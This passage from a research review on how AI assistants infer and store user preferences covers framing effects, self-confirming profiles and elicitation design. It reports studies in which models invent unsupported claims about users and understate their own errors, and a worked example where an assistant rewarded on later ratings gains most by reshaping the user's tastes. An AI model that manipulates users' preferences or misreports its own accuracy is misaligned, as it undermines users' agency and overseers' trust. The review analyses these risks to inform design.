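These results are compatible with those of Enisman and colleagues. The first choices in the lottery experiment involved no trade-off, so people had nothing to justify to themselves, and they could see the odds and prizes. The writer's choice is closer to the kind Brehm studied, because she has to give up some encouragement to get more frankness, and neither is expressed as a number.

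### When someone else's answer becomes one's own

Swapping people's choices also avoids Chen and Risen's objection, because the experimenter decides which option a person believes she chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped their choice for three pairs, as in the 2005 experiment with photographs. Participants detected about a third of the swaps, some only at the end.

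Participants then chose from the same pairs again. They picked the same face as before 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57 percent of the time after a swap. After swaps they had not noticed, the figure was 44 percent, meaning they more often chose the face they had first rejected. People probably miss more swaps when they care less about the choice, so the 57 percent figure, which includes every swap, is fairer.

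All of this took place in one session. In another study of faces, by Taya and colleagues, swaps changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

Political answers lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden how much they agreed with 12 proposals, such as moving control of schools from local to national government. Participants then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, but the tablet had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 48 percent of the altered answers and accepted the rest.

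Participants rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. After accepting a false answer, they switched from their original side 73 percent of the time within minutes and 41 percent of the time after a week. When their answers had not been altered, they switched 12 percent of the time after a week.

The 41 percent probably overstates the effect, because people were less confident about the answers whose alteration they accepted. The researchers also compared all the altered answers, whether or not people had corrected them, with the unaltered ones. In that comparison, the false feedback weakened people's original attitudes by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and by about 5 points after a week.

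Half the participants had to explain their answers as well as confirm them. Among accepted false answers, explaining added about 10 points to the initial shift. This comparison is tentative because people who had to explain also corrected more of the alterations, and the extra effect was not statistically significant across all altered answers. But a second experiment with 232 people reproduced the main findings. If an assistant has misrecorded the writer's preference, asking her to explain it could make the error harder to undo.

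### Recognizing one's own words

Experiments in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction* (Kramer, 2007) suggest that an assistant should be cautious about treating a user's satisfaction as proof that her profile is right. Kramer measured people's preferences and then offered them personalized recommendations. Novices were more likely to choose the recommendation that best matched their measured preferences when the questions had made it easy to see what preferences they were stating. Experts did not show this difference. The difference among novices disappeared when Kramer made their stated preferences harder to identify.

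Kramer argues that novices accept such recommendations because a transparent task helps them understand their own preferences. That understanding may be useful, but it also means that a novice's acceptance depends partly on recognizing her earlier answers in the recommendation. If the assistant tells the writer, "You asked for blunt feedback, so here it is," she may approve because the comment matches what she said, in which case her approval doesn't show that her earlier answer was right.

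### How a profile can confirm itself

So far, the early answer has persisted in the person. It can also persist because a system saved it, even if she forgets that she ever gave it. The loop would work like this:

1. The writer gives an answer, and the system saves it as a preference.
2. The assistant uses the profile to write its next response, so she sees fewer alternatives.
3. She reacts to what she sees.
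4. The system treats a favorable reaction as more evidence for the profile.

After one yes to the leading question from the section on inference, the system puts the probability that the writer wants blunt feedback at 0.82, when it should be 0.60. Suppose it then gives only blunt comments. Writers give a useful comment a thumbs up 80 percent of the time, whichever kind of feedback they prefer. The system uses the correct rate for writers who prefer blunt feedback but a rate of 40 percent for those who prefer gentle feedback, so each thumbs up doubles the odds it assigns to bluntness. After three, its estimate reaches 0.97. The correct probability is still 0.60, because the writer was rewarding useful comments, which both kinds of writer do equally often, and she never saw a gentle comment to compare with the blunt ones.

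An early error would fade if the later evidence were independent of it. If a profile is a simple average that starts with a 9, and the next nine observations are all 5, the average falls to 5.4. But if the 9 leads the assistant to show only comments scored between 8 and 10, and it infers the user's taste from the ones she accepts, the average can't fall below 8.

### Profiles that contain guesses

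A profile can also contain things the user never said. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The models did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked 143,616 resulting claims against each person's three facts.

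On average, 41.6 percent of a model's claims went beyond the facts. About three-quarters of these had no basis in the facts at all, and the rest relied on stereotypes about things like the person's job. The rate ranged from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A human who labeled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time about whether a claim went beyond the facts.

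The tasks account for part of the 41.6 percent rate. A model has to make things up to describe an apartment it knows nothing about, and the rates ranged from 27 percent for the more concrete tasks to 59 percent for the more imaginative ones. So the overall figure is not the share of false entries in a typical stored profile.

A pilot study came closer to measuring that. The 12 models kept a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation, and nine of them added inferred attributes at a steady rate, usually between 5 and 15 per round. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed at most 5 percent of their earlier inferences. However, the pilot used only two invented people, and the models had instructions to preserve earlier attributes. Sun and colleagues call the result suggestive.

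Asking a model to check its own work only partly solves the problem. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 percent of its claims as going too far, while the judge flagged 48.7 percent. Models' own labels helped separate their better-supported claims from their worse ones, but the models that reported the fewest problems tended to have more of them. This last pattern is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models.

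### Preferences that are out of date

Even an accurate profile entry can become outdated when the user's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes philosophical questions answered in a Socratic style. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks, but she mentions only the new job. An assistant that relies on her earlier statement will keep answering in a style she no longer wants.

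The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong options fits the old preference. If errors were spread evenly, models would pick that option in 25 percent of their wrong answers. All 25 models picked it more often, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of all questions correctly.

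Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, but how the questions were chosen may explain some of this. The researchers kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the conversation history, so a model that falls back on similar default guesses will do worse than chance.

The main problem was failing to infer the change, rather than forgetting the conversations. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. An error from a slanted question could be even harder to correct, because the user's history contains no new job or other event to suggest that the entry is wrong.

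To make the simulated changes realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5 percent of the 470 events that had taken place or were underway, two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, given how much people's repeated ratings vary.

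### Deciding what to save

One way to limit lasting errors is to save less. In *Prediction Is Not Memory*, Li (2026) argues that predicting what a user will do and deciding what to remember about her are separate problems. Someone may watch a video because it is popular that week, and a system could predict this correctly without learning anything lasting about her taste.

Li tested this on records of how people used a short-video platform. Each person's profile was an average of the features of the videos in their history. If h is the average over n earlier videos and c describes a new one, the updated profile is proportional to

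(n × h + w × c) / (n + w),

where w is 1 if the system saves the new video in full and 0 if it ignores it. An update counted as harmful if it made the profile less similar to what the person watched later.

| Rule | Share of videos saved | Harmful updates | Average similarity to later viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 100% | 22.5% | 0.754 |
| Save a random share | 78% | 17.5% | 0.752 |
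| Save what a trained filter considers safe | 77% | 14.5% | 0.753 |
| Save nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.745 |

The filter estimated the risk of each update from features such as how closely the new video resembled the person's recent and long-term viewing. It cut harmful updates by about 8 percentage points. About 5 of those points came from saving fewer updates, as the random rule shows, and the other 3 came from choosing better which ones to save. The models' confidence in predicting a person's next video was almost useless for spotting harmful updates. When only the last five videos were kept, 33 percent of updates were harmful, which was worse than saving everything.

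The differences in average similarity are tiny, and Li ran no live test of whether users noticed them. People's later viewing also depended on what the platform showed them. The filter is also limited in a cold start because it compares new evidence with a history that a new user does not have. When n is 0 in the formula, the first thing the system saves becomes the entire profile.

Some researchers require much more evidence before they count something as a lasting preference. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 benchmark users from pooled records of real social media activity. They gave each explicit signal, such as a like, one point and each implicit signal, such as lingering on a post, half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed only 3. By this standard, the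 writer's single "be blunt" would not even count as a short-term interest.

Those thresholds suit histories with thousands of events, but an assistant that waited for 20 explicit signals would be little help to a new user. Twenty yeses to questions with the same slant would also meet the threshold. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a memory module increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others. They use the term for habits such as bringing up a user's interests too often or where they don't belong.

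### Lock-in across a population

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim about society in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Language models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Developers then train new models on what those users say, so each round counts the same evidence again. Qiu and colleagues argue that the population will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

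In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With one person and one AI, the product of the weights must exceed 1, so at least one of them has to give the other's view more weight than its own. The result is therefore much more worrying for a model that learns from everyone than for one writer's profile. It also assumes that there is a true value to find, and there may not be one when someone constructs a preference on the spot.

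Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that drew on their own views, and the simulated people's opinions converged. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions. That fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, and in some cases diversity rose over time.

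### Which links have been tested

The evidence is strongest for changes in the person and weakest for the full loop between a user and her profile:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering or choosing changes later preferences | Experiments with people, with effects on political attitudes lasting about a week |
| Models make unsupported claims about users | Tests with invented people |
| Models act on outdated preferences | Simulated conversations, with the rate of change based on real people |
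| Saving everything can make a profile fit worse | Records of real behavior, without a live test |
| Narrower responses produce feedback that confirms a false profile | No direct test in these studies |

None of these studies followed a slanted first answer through a deployed assistant, from the saved profile to later responses and back to the user. A developer could do so by extending the randomized test from the previous section, replacing the two sets of samples with a blunt and a gentle wording. The assistant would save the answer for half of each group and discard it for the other half. After a month, all the writers would choose from the same wide range of comments.

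Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two wordings lead writers to choose bluntness levels 0.5 points apart when the assistant discards their answers, and 1 point apart when it saves them. Giving the answer would then account for half a point, and using the assistant with a saved profile would account for another half. If the saved profiles also produced comments that differed by 3 points, 2 of those points would be an error that existed only in the system, and deleting the profile would remove it.

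## Which preferences the system should try to serve

Before developers can score an assistant's profile of a user, they have to decide which preferences it should capture, and that choice is partly a moral one. A writer might say yes when the assistant asks "Should I be blunt?" and yes again a week later when it asks "Should I be gentle?" Collecting more answers can't settle which preference the profile should record, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the same behavior fits many accounts of what a person wants.

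Economists ran into this problem before AI researchers did. They had long judged policies by how well people's preferences were satisfied, and they inferred those preferences from people's choices. When choices change with how the options are framed, that method gives a different answer for each frame. Later proposals aim at four targets: the preference a person would have without her biases, the preferences that stay the same when the frame changes, the preferences she would endorse on reflection, and her opportunity to choose for herself.

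### The preference without the bias

When someone's choices contradict one another, an economist can treat some of them as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with correct reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find this approach in the work of several prominent behavioral economists. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", so the standard is supposed to be the person's own.

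An assistant with this target would try to work out which of her two yeses the writer would have given if she had known what the comments were like and had time to think. In the answer model with a frame term, it would try to estimate θ, the preference that remains after removing the effect of the question.

In some cases this works well. Energy companies often sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often miss the cheapest tariff when the options are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably treat this as a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how anyone perceives them. Similarly, the writer is clearly mistaken if she picks a comment without noticing that it refers to somebody else's essay.

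But most cases in this debate have no such ranking. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. It is hard to see why owning the mug for a few minutes should double its value, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another study, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Their hunger that day was a poor reason to want a Mars bar the following week, but it doesn't follow that an apple was the correct choice.

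Infante and colleagues argue that economists who purify preferences fill this gap by imagining an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has the true preferences, and the shell contains the moods, habits and limits of attention that distort them. These economists explain the shell in detail but offer no psychology of the agent, whose rationality they take for granted. In the writer's case, this agent would be an inner editor who already knows how blunt the comments should be. If she constructed both of her answers on the spot, there may be no such editor.

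Requiring her preferences to be consistent doesn't identify the right ones either. In a version of the Allais paradox, a standard problem in decision theory, many people make both of these choices:

- They prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- They prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000.

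Both options in the first pair include an 89 percent chance of $500,000. Without that shared chance, the two pairs are the same, so expected utility theory allows a person to choose the option with the bigger prize in both pairs or in neither, but not in only one.

Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and bases purification on the second. Suppose the writer wants to be published, believes blunt comments would help most, and asks for gentle ones. An assistant can notice that these attitudes clash without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside her has already resolved the clash. But she could resolve it by changing any of the three, and an assistant that picks one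 before she does is making the decision for her.

Hausman's position is also milder than the approach that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize in *‘On the Econ within’*, and they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse that approach. He endorses purification for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using it to steer people. The distinction between measuring and steering is harder to keep for an assistant, because it estimates what the writer wants in order to act on it a moment later.

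### What survives a change of frame

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on the choices a person makes consistently. Under their rule, option A counts as better for her than option B only if she never picks B when both are available, however the choice is framed. Applying the rule doesn't require a theory of which answers are mistakes.

Suppose the assistant asks the writer about three things, each in four ways. She always wants comments on structure before comments on grammar, and she always wants examples. She chooses blunt comments twice and gentle comments twice. The rule settles the first two matters but not whether comments should be blunt, which is what the assistant needed to know. Goldin and Reck make the same complaint about policy. They point out that the rule gives no information about people whose choices depend on the frame, who are the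 people a choice of frame affects.

The rule, if applied strictly, also becomes less useful as the evidence grows, because a single exception undoes a ranking. Suppose the writer prefers blunt comments but gives the wrong answer by accident 10 percent of the time. The chance that ten independent answers all match her preference is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A developer could require only nine matching answers out of ten, but would have to justify that threshold.

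Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of a person who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes what the person wants. The writer's deadline may work the same way, if she wants blunt comments only while she still has time to act on them.

A person can also make the same mistake under every frame. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, with one option set as the default. Some take the smaller payment whichever option is the default, so their choices look consistent. But they may still prefer the larger payment if they are impatient in a way they would not defend.

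### Counting the people who resist

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires seeing the same person under several frames, and a new user has usually seen only one. Goldin and Reck get around this by comparing groups, as in their data-sharing example. Suppose a developer randomly gives new writers a question that leans toward gentle comments or one that leans toward blunt ones. Thirty percent choose blunt comments when the question leans against them, and 70 percent do when it leans toward them. If nobody moves against the frame, the population divides like this:

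| Writers | Share | Question leans gentle | Question leans blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose blunt | 30% | Blunt | Blunt |
| Follow the question | 40% | Gentle | Blunt |
| Always choose gentle | 30% | Gentle | Gentle |

Write Y₀ for the share who choose blunt comments against the frame and Y₁ for the share who choose them with it. Among people who would choose the same way under both questions, the share who prefer bluntness is

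Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Sixty percent of writers are consistent, and half of that group prefer bluntness. The preferences of the other 40 percent are unknown. If a share q of that 40 percent prefer bluntness, the share of all writers who do is 0.3 + 0.4q, which could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

One way Goldin and Reck suggest to narrow that range is to find something, such as time pressure, that changes how likely people are to follow the frame without changing what they want. Suppose the developer gives some writers longer to answer, and 48 percent of them choose blunt comments against the frame and 68 percent choose them with it. The group that always chooses bluntness has grown from 30 to 48 percent, and the group that always chooses gentleness from 30 to 32 percent. If the extra time made nobody easier to sway, 90 percent of the writers who stopped following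 the frame prefer bluntness (18 of the 20 percentage points). The range for the whole population shrinks to between 48 and 68 percent.

The method is much less informative about one new user. If she chooses blunt comments when the question leans gentle, she must belong to the 30 percent who always choose them, and the assistant has its answer. If she chooses blunt comments when the question leans blunt, she could belong to that 30 percent or to the 40 percent who go along with whatever they are asked. The chance that she prefers bluntness is then

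(0.3 + 0.4q) / 0.7,

which runs from 43 percent to 100 percent depending on q. Seventy percent of new writers will leave the assistant in this position, whichever question it asks. It could show her the other question as well, but Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people meet frames can itself affect their choices.

This example is also the worst possible case if some people do move against the frame. The same 30 and 70 percent would appear if no writer were consistent, with 70 percent following the question's framing and 30 percent going against it. Without the assumption that nobody moves against the frame, the data are consistent with any share of writers, from none to all, preferring bluntness.

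Goldin and Reck's method does not settle whether the 40 percent who follow the frame have a preference to find. If they have none that ought to count, a view Goldin and Reck associate with Baruch Fischhoff's work, the analysis should stop with the consistent 60 percent. The assistant still has to write comments for the rest, and the obvious fallback is whatever most people like. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against such fallbacks because, for example, a person in the minority on tone, detail and formality gets a bad fit on all three. That argument is persuasive for writers who always choose gentle comments, but less so for writers whose choices depend on how the question is framed, since they may have no settled preference for the average to override.

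### What she would endorse on reflection

Another way to choose between conflicting answers is to ask which one the person would stand by after thinking it over. The writer may want praise tonight but be grateful next month that she got criticism instead. But an assistant that talks to her every day also affects what she will think next month.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate, rather than simply find out what people prefer and supply it. An assistant helping the writer would then act as a good editor should, and tell her that the middle of the essay doesn't hold together, whatever she typed about tone. But good editors differ in how blunt they are, so the role alone doesn't settle how blunt the assistant should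 be either.

Carroll and colleagues, in separate work, model the influence directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, summarize the approach. In most of machine learning, the reward function stays fixed while the system acts. Carroll and colleagues make it part of the situation that the system's actions can change. Suppose, with invented scores, that the writer now likes gentle feedback, but that a year of blunt feedback would give her a taste for it:

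| A year of | Scored by her present taste | Scored by the taste for bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle feedback | 7 | 4 |
| Blunt feedback | 3 | 9 |
| No feedback | 5 | 5 |

If the assistant serves her present taste, it should give her gentle feedback. But if the developer rewards the assistant for her rating at the end of the year, the highest rating it can get is 9, and it can get that only by changing what she likes. The training would not distinguish changing her taste from helping her.

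Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods already favor some of a person's preferences over others, usually implicitly. Methods that infer goals from a person's demonstrations favor her early preferences. Training on human feedback favors her later judgments, after she has interacted with the system. Recommender systems favor whatever engages her at the moment.

A cautious developer might allow only conduct that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could have. Carroll and colleagues consider a criterion of this kind. In the table, giving no feedback scores 5 under both of her possible tastes. Gentle feedback fails the criterion because it scores 4 under the taste for bluntness, and blunt feedback fails because it scores 3 under her present taste, so only giving no feedback passes. Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion to lead to inaction often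 in real settings too.

They conclude that developers should govern an assistant's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their model, a person's next preferences and beliefs depend on her present ones, on what the system does and on how it presents things. The wording of a question therefore belongs to what the developer has to control. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints, which would apply to the writer roughly as follows:

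- *Inner coherence:* the assistant should not set her immediate wants against her goals, her idea of herself as a writer or her broader values.
- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back at the end, she should not wish that it had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence:* the assistant may shift what she wants only so far and so fast.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, for instance about how editors usually talk.
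- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Let dₜ be the gap at time t between the preferences the user is expected to have with the assistant and those she would have had under some comparison condition. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ.

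Suppose her preferred level of bluntness over four months is 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, and would have stayed at 5 if the assistant had not commented. The gaps are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3. This exceeds a budget of 2, so the assistant has influenced her too much. But a human editor might have moved her to 5, 5.3, 5.7 and 6. Compared with the editor, the gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the same assistant is within the budget. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the context, and suggest that in education it could be a human tutor. They leave developers to choose the comparison, the budget and the limit.

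The main objection to relying on reflection is that a person's setting also shapes what they endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end. After a year of blunt feedback, the writer would like bluntness and approve of the feedback she got, but she would also approve of a year of gentle feedback, because she would still like gentleness. Both assistants satisfy the endorsement constraint, so it can't be used to choose between them.

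A single evening's reflection has the same weakness. Infante and colleagues cite research on "focusing illusions", in which people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about. If the assistant asks the writer to reflect on her ambitions, it influences the result, even if she thinks carefully and nobody misleads her.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which changes count as improvements. It does make developers write down their assumptions. They also warn that leaving a person's existing preferences alone is the wrong standard in cases such as addiction, where respecting her agency may require trying to change them.

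### Leaving the choice to her

Sugden, one of the critics of purification, favors a standard that doesn't depend on finding anyone's true preferences. He argues that people have reason to want opportunities even if their preferences are unstable, because they may want to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have. By that standard, an assistant serves the writer well if she can easily get blunt or gentle comments, whichever she wants at the time. It could do this by following her latest instruction, saving little about her and making the alternatives easy to reach.

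OpenAI makes a related argument for having its models follow instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers models that follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The passage is about society rather than tone, but it rests on the same wish to avoid deciding for other people.

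With this approach, users lose some of the help that inference could provide, because they have little opportunity to choose options they don't know about. The patient with back pain from the first section doesn't know that she should mention her lack of medical training, so an assistant that waits for instructions may give her an answer suited to a physical therapist. A writer who has never heard of narrative distance can't ask for comments on it.

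An assistant also can't avoid influencing people by holding back. Thaler and Sunstein make this point with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director can't just give them what they would choose on their own, because their choice depends on where she puts the food, and she has to put it somewhere. An assistant likewise has to write its first comment in some tone. Offering a menu of tones doesn't avoid the problem, because the assistant still has to list one of them first.

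Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the cafeteria director should arrange the food however she thinks will make customers best off. Sugden's standard supports the more modest conclusion that it still matters whether customers can reach both the apples and the cakes, even if the display affects what they take.

### OpenAI's stated target

The Model Spec that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 combines several of these targets. According to Newsroom America, its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI explains as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another of its five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

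These two values can conflict. The Spec's warning against privately deciding what someone "really" wants comes from a passage on this conflict, quoted by Mowshowitz. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails where people need it most. The Spec therefore tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or might realize that a harder choice serves her deeper commitments. The model can raise such considerations when appropriate, but "its role is to support that process" of deliberation, and it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

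This rules out acting on a purified preference without asking the user, even when the model has predicted it correctly. In the Spec, reflection is valuable as something the user does herself, not as a result the model calculates for her. Mowshowitz reads the broader position as an instruction to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. The Spec also overlaps with the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, since its value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

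Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email has this problem, since most people would agree that it deserves a second look and the user can easily imagine regretting sending it. It is less clear when a model should question a request for gentle comments, or which considerations it should raise.

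The Spec is also a statement of intent. According to KIberblick, OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Where the targets part ways on the draft

All four targets allow the assistant to tell the writer that the middle of her essay doesn't hold together, but they conflict over how it should tell her. Suppose she typed "be blunt" a month ago, when the assistant asked what would help her get published. Tonight, just before sending the essay to a magazine, she types "be gentle". Based on its experience with other writers, the assistant predicts that she would later be glad of blunt comments.

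| Target | Comments tonight | What the assistant saves |
|---|---|---|
| The preference without the bias | Blunt, if it puts tonight's request down to nerves; gentle, if it puts the earlier one down to bravado | The answer it considers free of error |
| What survives a change of frame | A default tone, because her answers conflict | Only what she has always chosen, such as structure before grammar |
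| What she would endorse on reflection | It reminds her of her earlier answer and asks which she wants now | Her decision, subject to whether she still stands by it later |
| Her opportunity to choose | Gentle, with a blunt version available | Nothing about tone |

The second row assumes that the deadline is only a frame. If the deadline changes which comments are useful to her, because she has no time left to rewrite the middle, her answers don't conflict, and the assistant should give gentle comments tonight and blunt ones on the next early draft.

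Suppose the assistant reminds her of what she said a month ago, and she replies, "I know. Gentle, please." An assistant that serves her opportunity to choose writes gentle comments, as it would have without the reminder. One that follows OpenAI's Spec also writes gentle comments, because it has raised the consideration and she has decided. One that relies on consistent choices still has conflicting choices on record, so it uses its default. One that looks for the preference behind the bias may conclude that her nerves are still affecting her answer and write blunt comments, even though she has now asked for gentle ones twice.

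## How to design elicitation that resists question effects

All four targets depend on what the assistant learns from the writer, and its questions can change what she tells it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) addressed this problem in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* with a "building code", which Carenini and Poole later brought into AI research. The code describes faults that can arise when people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them.

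One fault is working on the wrong problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote a warning from Payne and colleagues that people may use "options or objectives that would not be most critical to them upon reflection". An opening question about tone could lead the writer to do this, so the assistant should ask about her aims first. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) had already argued similarly in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that surveys asking what people would pay to protect nature make unrealistic mental demands, and that people should first be helped to organize their values.

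Another fault, described earlier, is the tendency to avoid trade-offs. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) reviews remedies that researchers have proposed for particular distortions. An interviewer can ask for the same preference on several scales if answers depend on the response scale, and can describe the problem in several ways if answers depend on the description.

These remedies take time, and a new user who wants comments on an essay won't sit through a professional interview. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports trying the code with two managers of oyster habitat. Their answers appeared free of the prominence effect, the extra weight people give the most important attribute when they choose. But two people are too few to show that the procedure works.

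### A shorter code for an assistant

An assistant could follow a simpler, ten-step version. None of the studies covered here tested all ten steps together, and several are inferences from research on other problems.

| Step | Main cost | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only if the answer would change the response | The assistant may misjudge what matters | Partly: people dislike needless effort |
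| Allow "no preference", "it depends" and "show me" | Some people will take the easy way out | Partly: such options change survey answers |
| Pair an abstract question with a comparison | More to read, and the samples can steer her | Partly: the two often disagree |
| Balance the wording and order | A slant shared by all versions remains | Partly: it reveals question effects, but nobody tested whether it improves profiles |
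| Repeat one important question in another form | It uses up a question | As a check, but not as a cure |
| Treat disagreement as uncertainty | Responses become less personal | No |
| Prefer defaults that are easy to reverse | People tend to keep defaults | Partly: people like editable suggestions |
| Store each answer with its question and date | More personal data to protect | No |
| Let answers expire | She may have to repeat herself | No |
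| Show her the profile for correction | She may approve a mistake | Partly: people want control, but miss errors |

### Deciding whether to ask

A question can reduce the assistant's uncertainty without improving its response. Suppose comments in the right tone are worth 10 points to a writer, comments in the wrong tone are worth 4, and 30 percent of writers want bluntness. If the assistant writes gently without asking, its comments are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points on average. Now suppose it asks "Should I be blunt?", and 80 percent of the writers who want bluntness and 20 percent of the others say yes. If it follows their answers, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points. The question is worth asking if the interruption takes away less than 0.6 points.

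Now suppose only 10 percent of writers want bluntness. A yes raises the probability to 31 percent, so the assistant should write gently whatever she says. The question has no value for tonight's comments, even though its expected information gain is 0.10 bits. Her answer could still help in a later session, when other evidence might combine with it to change the decision.

Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) studied how much effort people will accept when stating their preferences, in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*. In the first of three studies, people rated several ways of stating their holiday preferences. They generally preferred the easier methods but also liked some harder ones that let them express more or understand their own preferences better. In an online rating experiment, people gave more detail about things they knew well or already had an opinion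 on. In the last study, participants did not want to enter every preference themselves if the system could suggest some.

So the writer may not mind describing what she hopes the essay will do, but ten sliders about tone would probably annoy her.

### Letting her not choose

If the assistant offers only "blunt" and "gentle", it will record a preference even for a writer who has none. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. The assistant could add "no preference", "it depends" and "show me". If the writer picks "no preference", it can use a default and stop asking. If she picks "it depends", it can ask what the answer depends on. If she picks "show me", it can offer samples or an explanation, since she may not yet have a preference to report.

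A drawback of offering "no preference" is that people with a weak but real preference may choose it to save time. The assistant can still learn from how they react to its comments. It should also save the "no preference" answers, because a developer who discards them will see only the people who stated a preference and may conclude that nearly everyone has firm views on tone.

### Showing the range first

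Carlson and Bond tested a simple way to make choices less sensitive to context. Before people chose, they read a list of features the options might have, without learning which option had which. For backpacks, the list mentioned materials such as canvas, nylon and rubber. The researchers expected people to form small opinions, such as "I like nylon", before the choice itself could influence them.

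Students took part in four experiments. In the backpack study, the page showed pictures of either dollar bills or clouds, meant to draw attention to price or comfort. In the holiday study, people had booked two destinations and had to say either which booking they would keep or which they would cancel. The hotel studies added a third hotel that was clearly worse than one of the original two, which tends to make that original hotel look better. In the last study, people wrote their own lists of features.

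| Study | Participants analyzed | Effect of context without a list | Effect with a list |
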